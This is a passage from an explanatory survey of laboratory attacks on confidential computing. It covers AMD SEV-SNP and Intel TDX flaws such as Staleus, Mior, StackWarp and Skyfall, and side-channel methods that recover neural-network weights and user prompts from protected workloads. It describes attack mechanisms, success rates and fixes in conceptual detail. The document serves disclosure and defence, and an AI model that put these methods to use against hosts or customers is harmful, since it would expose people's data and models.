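The attack worked on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor. In 100,000 trials, the host turned on debugging every time, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average and, rarely, up to 25. Forging measurements also worked every time. The host pauses the CVM during the change and restores the original page afterwards, so the customer might at most notice a short delay.

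Besides control of the hypervisor, the attacker needs a device that can read and write memory directly. AI servers easily meet this requirement because their graphics processors can do this.

### Staleus: a security processor that reads old data

The attack in XCA's *Staleus* (2026) involves cache coherence rather than redirection. Cache coherence keeps copies of the same data consistent across a chip. If a main core has changed a value in its cache and the PSP then reads that address, the hardware normally checks the caches and supplies the newer value.

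The PSP connects to the data fabric through a bridge that translates between two kinds of signal. One of the bridge's settings controls whether the PSP's requests check the caches. The hypervisor can change this setting and make the PSP use memory directly, whatever the caches contain.

The PSP and the main cores can then read different data from the same address. The PSP may read an old value while the current one is still in a cache, and a cache may later overwrite what the PSP writes. *CacheWarp* had already shown how to give a CVM old data by interfering with caches. Staleus does this to the PSP, the processor that is supposed to protect the CVM. The host uses the mismatch to forge the guest context page and turn on debugging.

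The attacker needs only control of the hypervisor. The researchers confirmed the attack on the EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and EPYC 9135 (Zen 5), the same models as in BreakFAST, and report a 100% success rate.

### Mior: a graphics card that gives the right answers

A processor can guard against lost writes by reading its data back. This check would detect Fabricked's attack, because reading from a location where no device responds returns only blank values. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how the host can pass the check by redirecting the PSP's traffic to a device it controls, which stores the data it receives.

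For this, the researchers used a graphics card's memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they believe the PSP checks the table's values by reading them back, and the card could return them correctly. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real RMP in main memory was still blank, including the entry that should have protected the table from the hypervisor.

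The host then rewrote the table's protections and turned on debugging in a CVM configured to forbid it, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious CVM obtained attestation reports that described a harmless CVM. Both tests also worked with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. The option doesn't prevent the debugging attack because the PSP does the decrypting.

To use Mior, an attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a suitable card. The researchers ran it on one Zen 5 chip. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but couldn't test them, because they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine whose BIOS they could change.

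AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026. Mior became public in November, together with Skyfall, a separate flaw inside the processor core. At that time, AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December.

| Attack | What goes wrong | What the host needs | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | A delayed cache write changes the finished table | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 |
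| Fabricked | The PSP's writes to the table disappear | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | The PSP writes to the chip's own controls | Hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 4, Zen 5 |
| Staleus | The PSP and the main cores see different data | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 |
| Mior | The PSP's writes go to a graphics card | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 |

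### Is control of the BIOS too much to assume?

Many server motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by their manufacturer, and some have a separate chip that checks the signature before the machine starts. The ETH Zurich group bought a board without such a restriction, so one could object that Fabricked and Mior would fail on the servers that clouds use.

Schlüter and colleagues answer that these checks have nothing to do with SEV-SNP. The checks belong to the motherboard, and AMD's threat model trusts neither the motherboard's manufacturer nor the operator. Large cloud companies often design their own motherboards, so they can also decide which BIOS those boards accept.

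Customers cannot tell whether a server's BIOS has been altered, because the attestation report does not cover the BIOS and no other part of SEV-SNP verifies it.

The objection has some force if the attacker is an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely. Such an intruder may be unable to replace a signed BIOS, so Fabricked and Mior are much harder for them than they appear in the table. This should somewhat reassure a customer who trusts the cloud company but fears a break-in, though it doesn't help against RMPocalypse, BreakFAST or Staleus, which need no change to the BIOS.

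AMD's response also counts against the objection. It has issued fixes for Fabricked and Mior but declined to fix the interposer attacks, saying they were out of scope.

Nobody has demonstrated any of these attacks on a live cloud service. Fabricked did not use a rented cloud server for its tests, partly because providers restrict firmware changes and partly because a faulty BIOS could have made the machine unusable.

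### Why one fix was not enough

AMD learned of Fabricked on 3 August 2025 and of BreakFAST and Staleus that September. When RMPocalypse became public in October, AMD already had reports of three more attacks with much the same result. It could not fix them together because each involved a different mistake in a different part of the chip.

To stop RMPocalypse, AMD must handle changes still waiting in a cache when protection passes from the memory controller to the RMP. For Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the PSP check that the device rules are locked, or lock them itself, and then redraw its map of memory. Neither step would prevent BreakFAST, in which the host moves the built-in units by a different route. Giersfeld and colleagues suggest locking the units' addresses before any untrusted software runs, and warn that the lock must also cover units missing from AMD's public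 lists. Stopping Staleus requires a lock on the bridge's cache setting, because the routes in that attack are all correct. Mior also involves routing, but the researchers say it is a separate flaw from Fabricked and unrelated to that attack's fix.

The separate mistakes share an assumption that the network delivers the PSP's reads and writes faithfully. XCA points out that the network's configuration is spread over dozens of components that affect one another, too many to test exhaustively or verify with a mathematical proof. More flaws of this kind are therefore likely, even after the fifth fix.

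A broader fix would be for the network to always send the PSP's memory requests to memory, as it already does for the main cores. The PSP could also give up its special privilege when handling ordinary requests from the hypervisor, which would have made BreakFAST's trick useless. The researchers say the second change may require new hardware, and outsiders cannot tell whether the first would.

A cryptographic check on the guest context page would also make sense, since the lack of one helps all five attacks. It would stop the attack that has an even chance of enabling the debug setting. But a host that controls the RMP could still swap or replay the CVM's other pages, so the check could not replace the RMP.

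Customers still have one useful defence against these five attacks, which TEE.fail took away on Intel's machines. The host forges a measurement, but it did not steal the attestation key in any of the demonstrations. AMD ties that key to the firmware version, so once a fix is out, a customer can require the new TCB version, and a server with old firmware should not be able to fake it.

Before that, the customer depends on cloud companies that may themselves be the attackers. Schlüter and colleagues describe this problem as peculiar to confidential computing, because the cloud companies have to install the patch and so must hear about a flaw before their customers do. The group chose to tell only AMD and let it coordinate the rest of the disclosure. The public learned of Fabricked in April 2026, about eight months after AMD did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity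 Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

### How Intel and Arm differ

Intel also treats the BIOS as untrusted, but it has no separate security processor like AMD's PSP. Instead, Intel-signed modules running on the main cores check that the BIOS has configured the machine correctly. The TDX module also runs on the main cores and writes each CVM's page tables itself, so it doesn't need an inverted table to catch a dishonest hypervisor. XCA says that Staleus does not apply to TDX because there is no second processor whose view of memory could become inconsistent with that of the main cores.

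It is unknown whether attacks like Fabricked or BreakFAST would work on Intel's chips. The researchers wanted to examine Intel's checks but gave up because the checks are proprietary and undocumented. A team at Google had earlier considered what a malicious BIOS could do to TDX and found no weakness, but it too complained that specifications and source code were missing. Intel's chips contain a separate processor, the Management Engine, with access to many internal connections. Giersfeld and colleagues could not determine whether a host might misuse it as a deputy.

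AMD, by contrast, has published much of the PSP's firmware and start-up code, and the ETH Zurich group relied on both throughout. The two companies' records on this kind of attack may differ partly because outsiders can study AMD's chips more easily. Intel's design has also had serious faults. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

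Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), relies on trusted software running on the main cores. *DevLore* (2024) describes a design in which the most privileged level runs only trusted firmware, and a separate area holds the CVMs and a small program that manages them. Arm's documents indicate that every piece of start-up software will need a valid signature, which should prevent a malicious BIOS from running early in the process. But Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which can each add their own helper processors and internal network. The researchers could not test whether those additions reintroduce the problem because they had no commercial chip with CCA.

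## StackWarp and Skyfall: flaws inside the processor core

A CVM has its own encryption key and protected memory, but it shares processor cores with the hypervisor, including their caches and internal settings. Two laboratory attacks on AMD servers exploited this in 2026. In January, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that a host can change what a program inside a CVM does by switching a setting on the core it runs on. In November, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented *SKYFALL*, in which a host reads data that a CVM has left in a core's cache. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor but no physical access.

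### What a CVM shares with its host

The hardware protects a CVM's memory and saved registers, but it doesn't give the CVM private copies of the core's working parts, such as its caches and predictors. A predictor guesses what a program will need next so the core doesn't have to wait. Caches and predictors keep traces of whatever ran last.

The CVM and the host can also use a core at the same time. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, makes one physical core appear to the operating system as two. These two logical cores, called sibling threads, have separate registers but share the physical core's arithmetic units and caches. When one thread is waiting for data, the other can use the idle parts, so the core gets more work done. The hypervisor decides what runs on each thread, so it can put a CVM on one and its own code on the other.

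Sharing can lead to a leak, which breaks confidentiality because the host learns something about the CVM's data, or to a fault, which breaks integrity because the host makes the CVM compute something wrong. An attacker can often use a fault to get secrets as well.

Giner, Neela and Gruss, of Graz University of Technology, found a leak in how SEV-SNP keeps its caches consistent. The hypervisor may need to read a CVM's encrypted memory, for example to move the CVM to another server. The cache can therefore hold an encrypted copy of some data for the hypervisor or a decrypted copy for the CVM, and using one makes the processor remove the other. A hypervisor that finds its copy gone can infer that the CVM has just used that piece of memory. The hypervisor doesn't learn the content, but if a program accesses different memory locations depending on a secret, the hypervisor can work out the secret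 from those locations.

AMD doesn't plan to stop leaks of this general kind. In its reply to the SNPeek study, AMD classed all the side channels shown there as known and out of scope, and advised developers to write constant-time code. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to a side-channel study of Intel's TDX, repeats this advice. It is reasonable for a cryptography library, but developers write very little other software that way.

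### Running a CVM one instruction at a time

A core executes billions of instructions a second, so a host that checks the cache only occasionally sees the combined effects of many instructions. Single-stepping lets the host observe the effects of each instruction separately. The host times an interrupt to pause the CVM after one instruction, examines the shared parts of the core, and then lets the CVM run one more instruction. Wilke demonstrated this and released a software framework for single-stepping on SEV-SNP, so later researchers did not have to build their own.

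Intel's TDX includes a defence against single-stepping. The TDX module checks the time between interrupts and, if they come suspiciously fast, runs a few more of the CVM's instructions before returning the core to the hypervisor.

In 2024, Wilke and his co-authors got around both parts of this defence with an attack called TDXdown. They manipulated the module's measure of elapsed time, so that single-stepping looked like ordinary use. They also found that the countermeasure leaks how many instructions the CVM has executed. That was enough to recover a signing key from wolfSSL, a cryptography library, because the count depended on the one-time numbers used in its signatures. Still, Intel had at least tried to prevent single-stepping, and it can improve its defence, which is in software, without changing the chip.

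### CacheWarp and Heckler

Faults are more serious for AMD because SEV-SNP added integrity protection, which earlier versions of SEV lacked. CacheWarp, which Zhang and other researchers published in 2023, was the first software-only attack to break that protection. By making the processor discard a CVM's latest changes, they recovered an encryption key and logged in to a server without a password. They report that a microcode update stopped the attack on Zen 3 and that AMD fixed the flaw in Zen 4.

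Heckler, a 2024 attack from ETH Zurich, used false interrupts and worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work and run a short piece of code called a handler. The hypervisor must be able to send interrupts because it manages the CVM's devices. But one interrupt number is also an old way for a program to request a service from the Linux kernel. If the host sends that number, the kernel acts as if the program had made the request and puts the result in one of the program's registers. At the right moment, this can turn a failed password check into a successful one.

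The researchers used malicious interrupts to bypass authentication and gain administrator access to CVMs on both companies' hardware, according to SecurityWeek. AMD attributed the flaw to the way Linux supports SEV-SNP. That is partly fair, since a guest kernel can refuse unexpected interrupts, and defences against Heckler now exist. But it also means that a CVM's safety depends on software written long before developers considered the hypervisor a threat.

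### How StackWarp moves the stack pointer

Functions in a program often call other functions, and each must return to the place that called it. The program stores these return addresses, along with the functions' working data, in a region of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer holds the address of the top of the stack. When a function ends, the processor reads a return address from wherever the stack pointer points and continues running from that address.

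If the stack pointer is wrong by a few dozen bytes, the processor may use the return address of an earlier function and skip everything in between, or a function may read another function's data as its own. The attacker doesn't have to decrypt or alter any memory, because the program reads intact data from the wrong address.

Programs move the stack pointer so often that processors have a unit, the stack engine, to speed this up. It keeps a running total of recent changes so that the core doesn't have to update the register after each one. AMD's cores have an undocumented setting that turns the stack engine off. The hypervisor can change this setting from one sibling thread while a CVM runs on the other.

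Zhang and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA found that the two threads do not switch at the same time when the host turns the engine on or off. If the host turns it off while the other thread is performing stack operations, the data still reaches memory but the stack pointer does not move. When the host turns the engine back on, the core applies the missing change all at once. The host can therefore prepare a stack-pointer shift of a chosen size while the CVM is paused and release it as the CVM resumes.

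The host can shift the pointer by up to 640 bytes in either direction at a time, and can repeat the shift. In 100 trials with single-stepping, 92 shifts reached the CVM with single-instruction precision, and no trial crashed the CVM or the host. StackWarp gives the host finer control than CacheWarp, which could only bring back an old value, because the host can choose how far the pointer moves.

In August 2025, AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) acknowledged work at ETH Zurich on information leaking through this unit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Zurich group had already identified the same setting as a way to stop the leak, since the engine leaks nothing when it is off.

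### From a shifted pointer to control of the guest

The researchers turned this fault into four attacks. One recovers a private key from a program that signs messages with RSA, a widely used cryptographic method. RSA has a public number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. To save time, many programs do the signing calculation once for *p* and once for *q* and then combine the results. Suppose a fault spoils only the part for *p*. The correct signature *S* and the faulty signature *F* of the same message then still leave the same remainder when divided by *q*, so their difference is a multiple of *q* but not of *p*:

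*q* = gcd(*S* − *F*, *N*)

Here gcd means the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. In an invented example, *N* is 77, the correct signature is 38 and the faulty one is 16. The difference is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11. Since 77 / 11 = 7, the attacker has both primes and can compute the private key from them.

The researchers shifted the stack pointer at a randomly chosen point in the calculation, and 49 of 100 attempts produced a usable faulty signature. Any one of these signatures was enough to recover the full 2,048-bit key.

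The next attack targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. To check a password, OpenSSH calls a function to fetch the stored password record, then compares that record with the password entered. The host shifted the pointer just as the fetching function ended, so the program skipped the comparison and returned the record itself to the code that had requested the check. The record was not zero, and the C programming language treats any value other than zero as "yes", so OpenSSH accepted the login. The attack worked in seven of ten attempts, each of which took at most eight seconds.

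A user with an ordinary account could then become the administrator. The program sudo doesn't ask for a password if the user is already the administrator, whose user number is 0. While the kernel was reporting the user's number, the host shifted the pointer for a single instruction and then shifted it back. As a result, sudo received 0 as the user's number. The attack succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts.

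The last attack ran code in the guest's kernel by moving the stack pointer to data that an attacker's program had placed in memory. It worked in all ten attempts, but the researchers ran it on a laptop processor that their list of test machines marks as lacking SEV, so they demonstrated the method without breaking into a protected machine. They also assumed that the attacker already knew where the kernel was in memory.

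Attestation doesn't detect the attack, because the measured software stays unchanged. On an AI server, an intruder with administrator rights inside the CVM could read prompts before they reach the GPU. An operator who builds a CVM only to serve a model can leave out remote login and sudo, which would block the two attacks as the researchers carried them out. But the model server and the kernel also have stacks, so a determined host would look for a target there instead.

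### The microcode fix and the cost of turning off SMT

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the synchronisation flaw on all eight processors they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Six were desktop or laptop chips, which have no confidential virtual machines to attack. The two server chips were a Zen 2, which has only older versions of SEV, and the Zen 4 EPYC 9124 used for the login and sudo attacks. The researchers also claim attacks on SEV-SNP on Zen 5, although the only Zen 5 chip they list is a desktop model. AMD removed most of the doubt by listing the Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server lines as affected in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

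A microcode update can fix StackWarp, because the hypervisor has no legitimate need for the setting. AMD released the update in July 2025, six months before the attack became public, and operators can load it without restarting the server. The researchers expected that blocking the setting would not reduce performance. Customers can check the TCB version to see whether the update is installed, but AMD did not add the required version numbers to its bulletin until 27 February 2026, six weeks after publishing it.

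AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10 (low severity), judging that it causes no loss of confidentiality and only a slight loss of integrity. That is hard to reconcile with attacks that stole an RSA key and gained an administrator login.

On a server without the update, turning off SMT stops the attack because the host then has no sibling thread to work from. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as a stopgap but give no figure for the lost capacity. A cloud company that rents out threads would have half as many to rent. Computing power should fall by less than half, because the two threads were sharing one core's arithmetic units. The exact loss depends on how much time programs spend waiting for data. AI servers do most of their calculation on the GPU, so they may lose less than other servers, unless the main processor can already barely keep the GPU busy.

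AMD has also announced a narrower option, SMT protection, which keeps the sibling thread idle only while a CVM is running. The attestation report shows whether it is on, so customers wouldn't have to rely on the operator's claim. But the standard version of KVM did not yet support the option, and the researchers could not test it.

Software inside the CVM can partly protect itself by using a shadow stack, in which the processor keeps a second copy of each return address and stops the program if the two differ. This should defeat attacks that send a program to the wrong place, such as the one on the kernel, but not the sudo attack, which changes data and leaves the return addresses alone. Constant-time code doesn't help either, because it prevents leaks and StackWarp is a fault attack.

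The researchers ran the same search for dangerous settings on an Intel Xeon server with TDX. Some settings crashed the machine, but none changed anything inside the CVM. The result is encouraging for Intel, but the search covered only one processor model and one way of interfering with a core. It also did not examine Intel's TDX software, where Kovacs reported critical flaws.

### Skyfall: reading what a failed start leaves behind

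Skyfall is a leak, but a much more direct one than watching which memory a CVM uses. It recovers the data itself.

The attack exploits a shortcut in the cache nearest the core. An address narrows the data's possible location to a small group of slots. To avoid searching them all, AMD's processors guess the slot from a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag. Two different addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the processor then checks the guess against the full address. Before that check finishes, it may start working with the wrong data, and the timing of later instructions can reveal what that data was. AMD calls flaws of this type Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA) and first disclosed them in July 2025.

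Earlier TSA research dealt with the virtual addresses that ordinary programs use. Skyfall shows that the processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for addresses that only the processor uses. A hypervisor can therefore choose an ordinary address with the same micro-tag as data it is forbidden to read.

The forbidden data still has to be in the cache. Each time the hypervisor restarts a CVM's paused virtual processor, the core loads the CVM's saved registers. The hypervisor can deliberately make the restart fail after the core has loaded part of the saved state. According to The Hacker News, the processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can read what remains.

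In this way, the team recovered register values from a CVM. They also recovered a disk-encryption key, but for that they first changed the CVM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real host could not make that change unnoticed, because a different kernel gives a different measurement.

Recovering the register values doesn't depend on this preparation, and the altered kernel solved only the problem of timing. The team says a real attacker could instead single-step the CVM until the key reaches the registers. StackWarp's login attack has shown that a host can find a particular instruction inside an unmodified program on SEV-SNP. A disk encryption program also uses its key repeatedly, so the host would get many chances. But nobody has shown the complete attack on an unprepared CVM, and it may be slow or unreliable. If it works, the host could decrypt everything the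 CVM keeps on that disk, which might include a model's weights.

Skyfall can also read a CVM's ordinary memory, but only within narrow limits, so it is poorly suited to copying a long prompt. Outside CVMs, the team recovered decrypted microcode updates, which AMD distributes only in encrypted form, and the contents of the server firmware's protected memory. Unlike Mior, Skyfall doesn't change data or forge attestations.

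### Fixes that need the host's help

AMD lists microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November. For the earlier TSA flaws, AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) told operators to combine new microcode with operating system and hypervisor updates. This works well in an ordinary cloud, where the customer trusts the hypervisor. A CVM's owner can't rely on the hypervisor to clear data that the CVM is meant to hide from it. The owner needs microcode that clears the data by itself, and a TCB version that proves the server has that microcode.

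AMD has also corrected its earlier statement that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the first two main TSA flaws, and has added a third flaw, as The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported. Google had already protected its Zen 5 servers against leaks between virtual machines and between a virtual machine and the host. To stop leaks between programs inside one virtual machine, customers must install a kernel update and then stop and start the virtual machine, because a reboot isn't enough. Neither company reported any use of these flaws in real attacks.

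| Attack | Leak or fault | Demonstrated on | Where the fix goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | Fault: the CVM works with old data | SEV-SNP | Microcode on Zen 3; fixed in Zen 4 |
| Heckler | Fault: false interrupts change a program's results | SEV-SNP and TDX | The guest's kernel |
| TDXdown | Leak: the host follows the CVM's instructions | TDX | The TDX module and constant-time code |
| StackWarp | Fault: the stack pointer moves | SEV-SNP | Microcode |
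| Skyfall | Leak: the host reads saved registers | SEV-SNP | Microcode and platform firmware |

Microcode is a suitable fix for StackWarp and Skyfall because each depends on a specific mistake, either a setting that the hypervisor should not control or a cleanup that the processor leaves out. Microcode cannot remove the side channels that come from sharing a core. To avoid those, a customer would need cores that the host never uses while the CVM is running, and caches that the processor empties before the host uses those cores again.

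## HyperTheft and later work: recovering models and prompts from protected workloads

A host that cannot steal a key, forge an attestation or break into a CVM can still see which memory an AI model uses, when encrypted values change and how much data leaves the machine. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used this information to build working copies of small neural networks and recover nearly complete prompts. All of these attacks were carried out in the laboratory.

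### HyperTheft: a copy that does the same job

A standard neural network performs the same steps at the same addresses whatever its weights are, so timing and memory-access side channels reveal little about the weights. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the host can watch the ciphertext instead when encryption is deterministic. Each time the network writes an intermediate result to memory, the host records a 1 if the ciphertext at that address stays the same and a 0 if it changes, producing a long string of bits for each run.

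Networks often repeat values, even though they calculate with fractions that rarely coincide, because they pass their results through functions that turn many values into a few. A common one, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so the network often writes a zero over a zero. Which results are negative depends partly on the weights.

The bits contain far too little information to work out every weight, and an almost correct list would be useless because a few wrong values among ten million can ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for different weights that perform the same task. They trained a second network, called a hyper-network, that takes the string of bits and produces a full set of weights for a copy.

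The attacker can train the hyper-network without interacting with the victim. They build their own small networks, each of which tells two kinds of image apart, and record the bits from each. The hyper-network generates weights from those bits, and the attacker adjusts it until the weights solve the task. About 28 practice tasks were enough, and none used the classes the victim recognised. Training took about seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. The attacker needs to know only what kind of input the victim takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it outputs a category or a number.

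| Network attacked | Task | Runs observed | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 1 | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| LeNet, ResNet | Small photographs, two classes | 1 | 90–95% | 77–83% |
| Vision Transformer (attention layers only) | Digits, two classes | 1 | 94–98% | 91–97% |
| ResNet | Photographs, ten classes | 10 | 90–95% | 68–73%, or 91–94% by a vote of 21 copies |

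The attacker needs only one recording for the vote, because the hyper-network can generate many copies from it. A copy also reveals a little about the training data. Using a copy, the researchers could correctly tell whether a particular X-ray had been in the training set about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and about 72% with the original weights.

Yuan and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack on a large language model. The largest model they attacked was an image model, and they recovered only its attention layers, assuming the rest was public. They handled ten classes by making a separate yes-or-no copy for each class. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, so it is hard to see how that method would scale. They also had to simulate the recordings for the smaller networks, because the tool they wanted to use did not yet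 work with current SEV-SNP firmware.

They did not test AMD's Ciphertext Hiding either. It should stop the software version of the attack, but not one that uses an interposer. TEE.fail's interposer captured only part of the memory traffic, but HyperTheft still gave promising results when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes. An attack using an interposer is therefore conceivable, though nobody has demonstrated it.

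*Cipher Steal* (2025) uses changes in ciphertext to recover a neural network's inputs, rather than its weights, without knowing the network's structure. On Intel's SGX, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how to recover weights from memory accesses. Some software, including code in widely used machine-learning frameworks, accesses different memory depending on the input to certain activation functions. *DNN Latency Sequencing* extracts only the number and types of a network's layers from SGX.

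### Partial shielding and its reused noise

Some systems use partial shielding, which puts only part of a model in the enclave. A company may use it to run its model on a customer's machine, where the enclave is small or slow and the GPU has no protection. The GPU does the heavy matrix multiplication, and the enclave holds a secret needed to use the weights on the GPU.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies TransLinkGuard, a design in which the company shuffles the rows of a weight matrix before delivery. The GPU's results are meaningless unless its inputs are shuffled in the same order, which only the enclave holds. The enclave also adds noise to the inputs, because otherwise the machine's owner could work out the order by comparing them before and after the shuffle.

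In an invented example, the weight matrix *W* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input *a* is (2, 5), so the correct answer is *aW* = (17, 24). The GPU holds the matrix with its two rows swapped.

1. The enclave adds the noise *m* = (2, 6) to the input, which gives (4, 11), and swaps the two numbers to get (11, 4).
2. The GPU multiplies (11, 4) by the swapped matrix and returns (37, 52).
3. The enclave subtracts the effect of the noise, *mW* = (20, 28), and is left with (17, 24).

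The last step is slow because calculating *mW* takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, it took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. A shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors, typically ten, and their effects when the program starts, then mix them in random proportions. This cut the time to 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

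The shortcut also makes the noise predictable. Suppose the enclave in the example has prepared only the vector (1, 3) and multiplies it by a new random number each time. The machine's owner controls the GPU and can therefore send the enclave any input. If the owner sends zeros, the enclave returns only noise, already swapped, such as (6, 2), (12, 4) or (15, 5). The first number is always three times the second. The owner then sends (1, 0) and gets back (12, 5). Subtracting the 1 from second place leaves (12, 4), which fits the pattern, while subtracting it from first place leaves (11, 5), which does not. The owner now knows the secret order, because the enclave must have moved the first number to second place.

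With ten vectors, standard linear algebra can find the pattern from about ten samples of noise, though nobody could spot it by eye. Saini and colleagues report that their attack always failed with fewer samples than vectors and always succeeded once it had enough.

| Model | Requests per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
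| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Unlike HyperTheft, this attack yields the exact weights. The stolen 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer had to run in the enclave.

Saini and colleagues tried three obvious fixes. Mixing randomly selected prepared vectors only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Preparing more vectors lengthened the attack in proportion, but a 128 MB enclave can hold at most about 56. Generating fresh noise every time stops the attack, but on a real SGX server it raised the wait for the first token from 3.61 to 187 seconds.

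The same shortcut breaks a related safeguard in Soter and TSQP, systems that mix test questions with known answers into the GPU's work to catch an owner who tampers with the results. Both build the questions from a small stored set, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

The researchers ran these attacks on simulations of the protocols and assumed that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run a large model at a usable speed. Whether a particular product is vulnerable therefore depends on whether it reuses its noise. Earlier, *Game of Arrows* (2025) had reported a different weakness, shared by the lightweight methods of disguising weights on an unprotected GPU.

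Researchers still propose new designs of this type. *SpliTEE* (2026) also adds noise to what the GPU receives and removes it in the enclave, and it leaves side channels out of scope. It argues for using an ordinary GPU because confidential ones are likely to be slower than the best unprotected ones. But a well-configured confidential GPU loses very little speed, so a cloud customer who can rent one has little reason to accept partial shielding. Partial shielding makes more sense on phones and other devices that lack confidential GPUs.

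### Reading a prompt as the model looks up its words

The law firm in the earlier example does not own the model and cares mainly about its contract. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host can read a prompt inside a TDX machine without decrypting it. The attack targets the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and converts each one into a number.

A tokenizer looks up each token's number in a large table. Each entry has a fixed place in memory, so a host that can see which places the tokenizer reads can work out the words. TDX lets the host temporarily block pages of a CVM's memory, which clouds need for tasks such as moving a CVM to another server. If the CVM touches a blocked page, it stops and the host can see which page it touched. A page holds many entries, so to narrow it down, the host times its own attempts to read the memory. These reads return no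 data, but their speed shows which 64-byte piece the CVM has just used.

The host first has to find the table. It poses as a customer, sends about 4,000 prepared prompts and watches which memory pages respond. This took roughly six hours for Llama 3.2, one of the two models attacked. Until the program restarts, the table stays in place and the host can read any customer's prompt from a single observation. The host needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights.

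The researchers tested 500 short questions on each model. After another language model tidied up the recovered text, it was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. They recovered more than half of the questions perfectly. They also made up 500 personal profiles and recovered complete credit card details from the raw recordings in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

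These tests ran the whole model on the main processor. Hornetz and colleagues argue that a confidential GPU would not stop the attack, because the tokenizer usually still runs on the main processor. They did not test this, but the argument is convincing because the attack does not rely on the work that would move to the GPU.

Intel replied that developers of software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following its side-channel guidance. Like AMD's advice to write constant-time code, this leaves tokenizer developers to fix the problem.

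### Models that skip part of their work

In some language models, many neurons contribute nothing for any given token. Serving software can save time by not loading their weights, but which memory it loads then depends on the text.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploited this in a TDX machine running PowerInfer, a serving program that skips weights this way. One neuron's weights typically fill at least one page of memory, so the host can block those pages to learn whether the model used that neuron. The host watches up to 100 neurons in the first layer, at most 0.028% of the relevant neurons in the model, and gets a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token.

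The attacker decodes the patterns later on its own computer. This requires a copy of the model, which is easy to get if the service uses a public model. Given the text recovered so far, the copy ranks the likely next tokens, and the attacker takes the first one that produces the observed pattern. This recovers the model's answer as well as the prompt.

Across five models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters each, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The monitoring slowed the models by 3.7 to 7.2%. When the researchers watched fewer neurons, the mistakes were often plausible words that a reader of the stolen text might not notice. For example, the date in a question about 19 April 1984 was recovered as 19 April 2001.

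A private adaptation of the model offers little protection. When the models had small added weights that the attacker lacked, four of the five still scored above 0.98 once the host watched 200 neurons, and the fifth reached 0.91 with 400. When the busiest half of the neurons moved to a GPU, out of the host's sight, three models still leaked everything, one scored 0.90 and one scored 0.03.

The attack applies only to services that skip weights on the main processor. Two of the five models do not do this naturally, so the researchers modified the software to make them skip weights. The risk is narrower than TDXRay's, because every language model that takes text needs a tokenizer. But Jo and colleagues did not have to send the service any prompts, so restricting who could use it would not have stopped them.

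A similar leak could affect mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. A host that saw which experts' weights the model loaded would get a pattern for each token, much as it does from neurons. Jo and colleagues name these models as another design whose behaviour depends on the input, but they did not test for this leak. Their method would not carry over directly to a confidential GPU, because the host cannot block the memory pages that hold the experts' weights.

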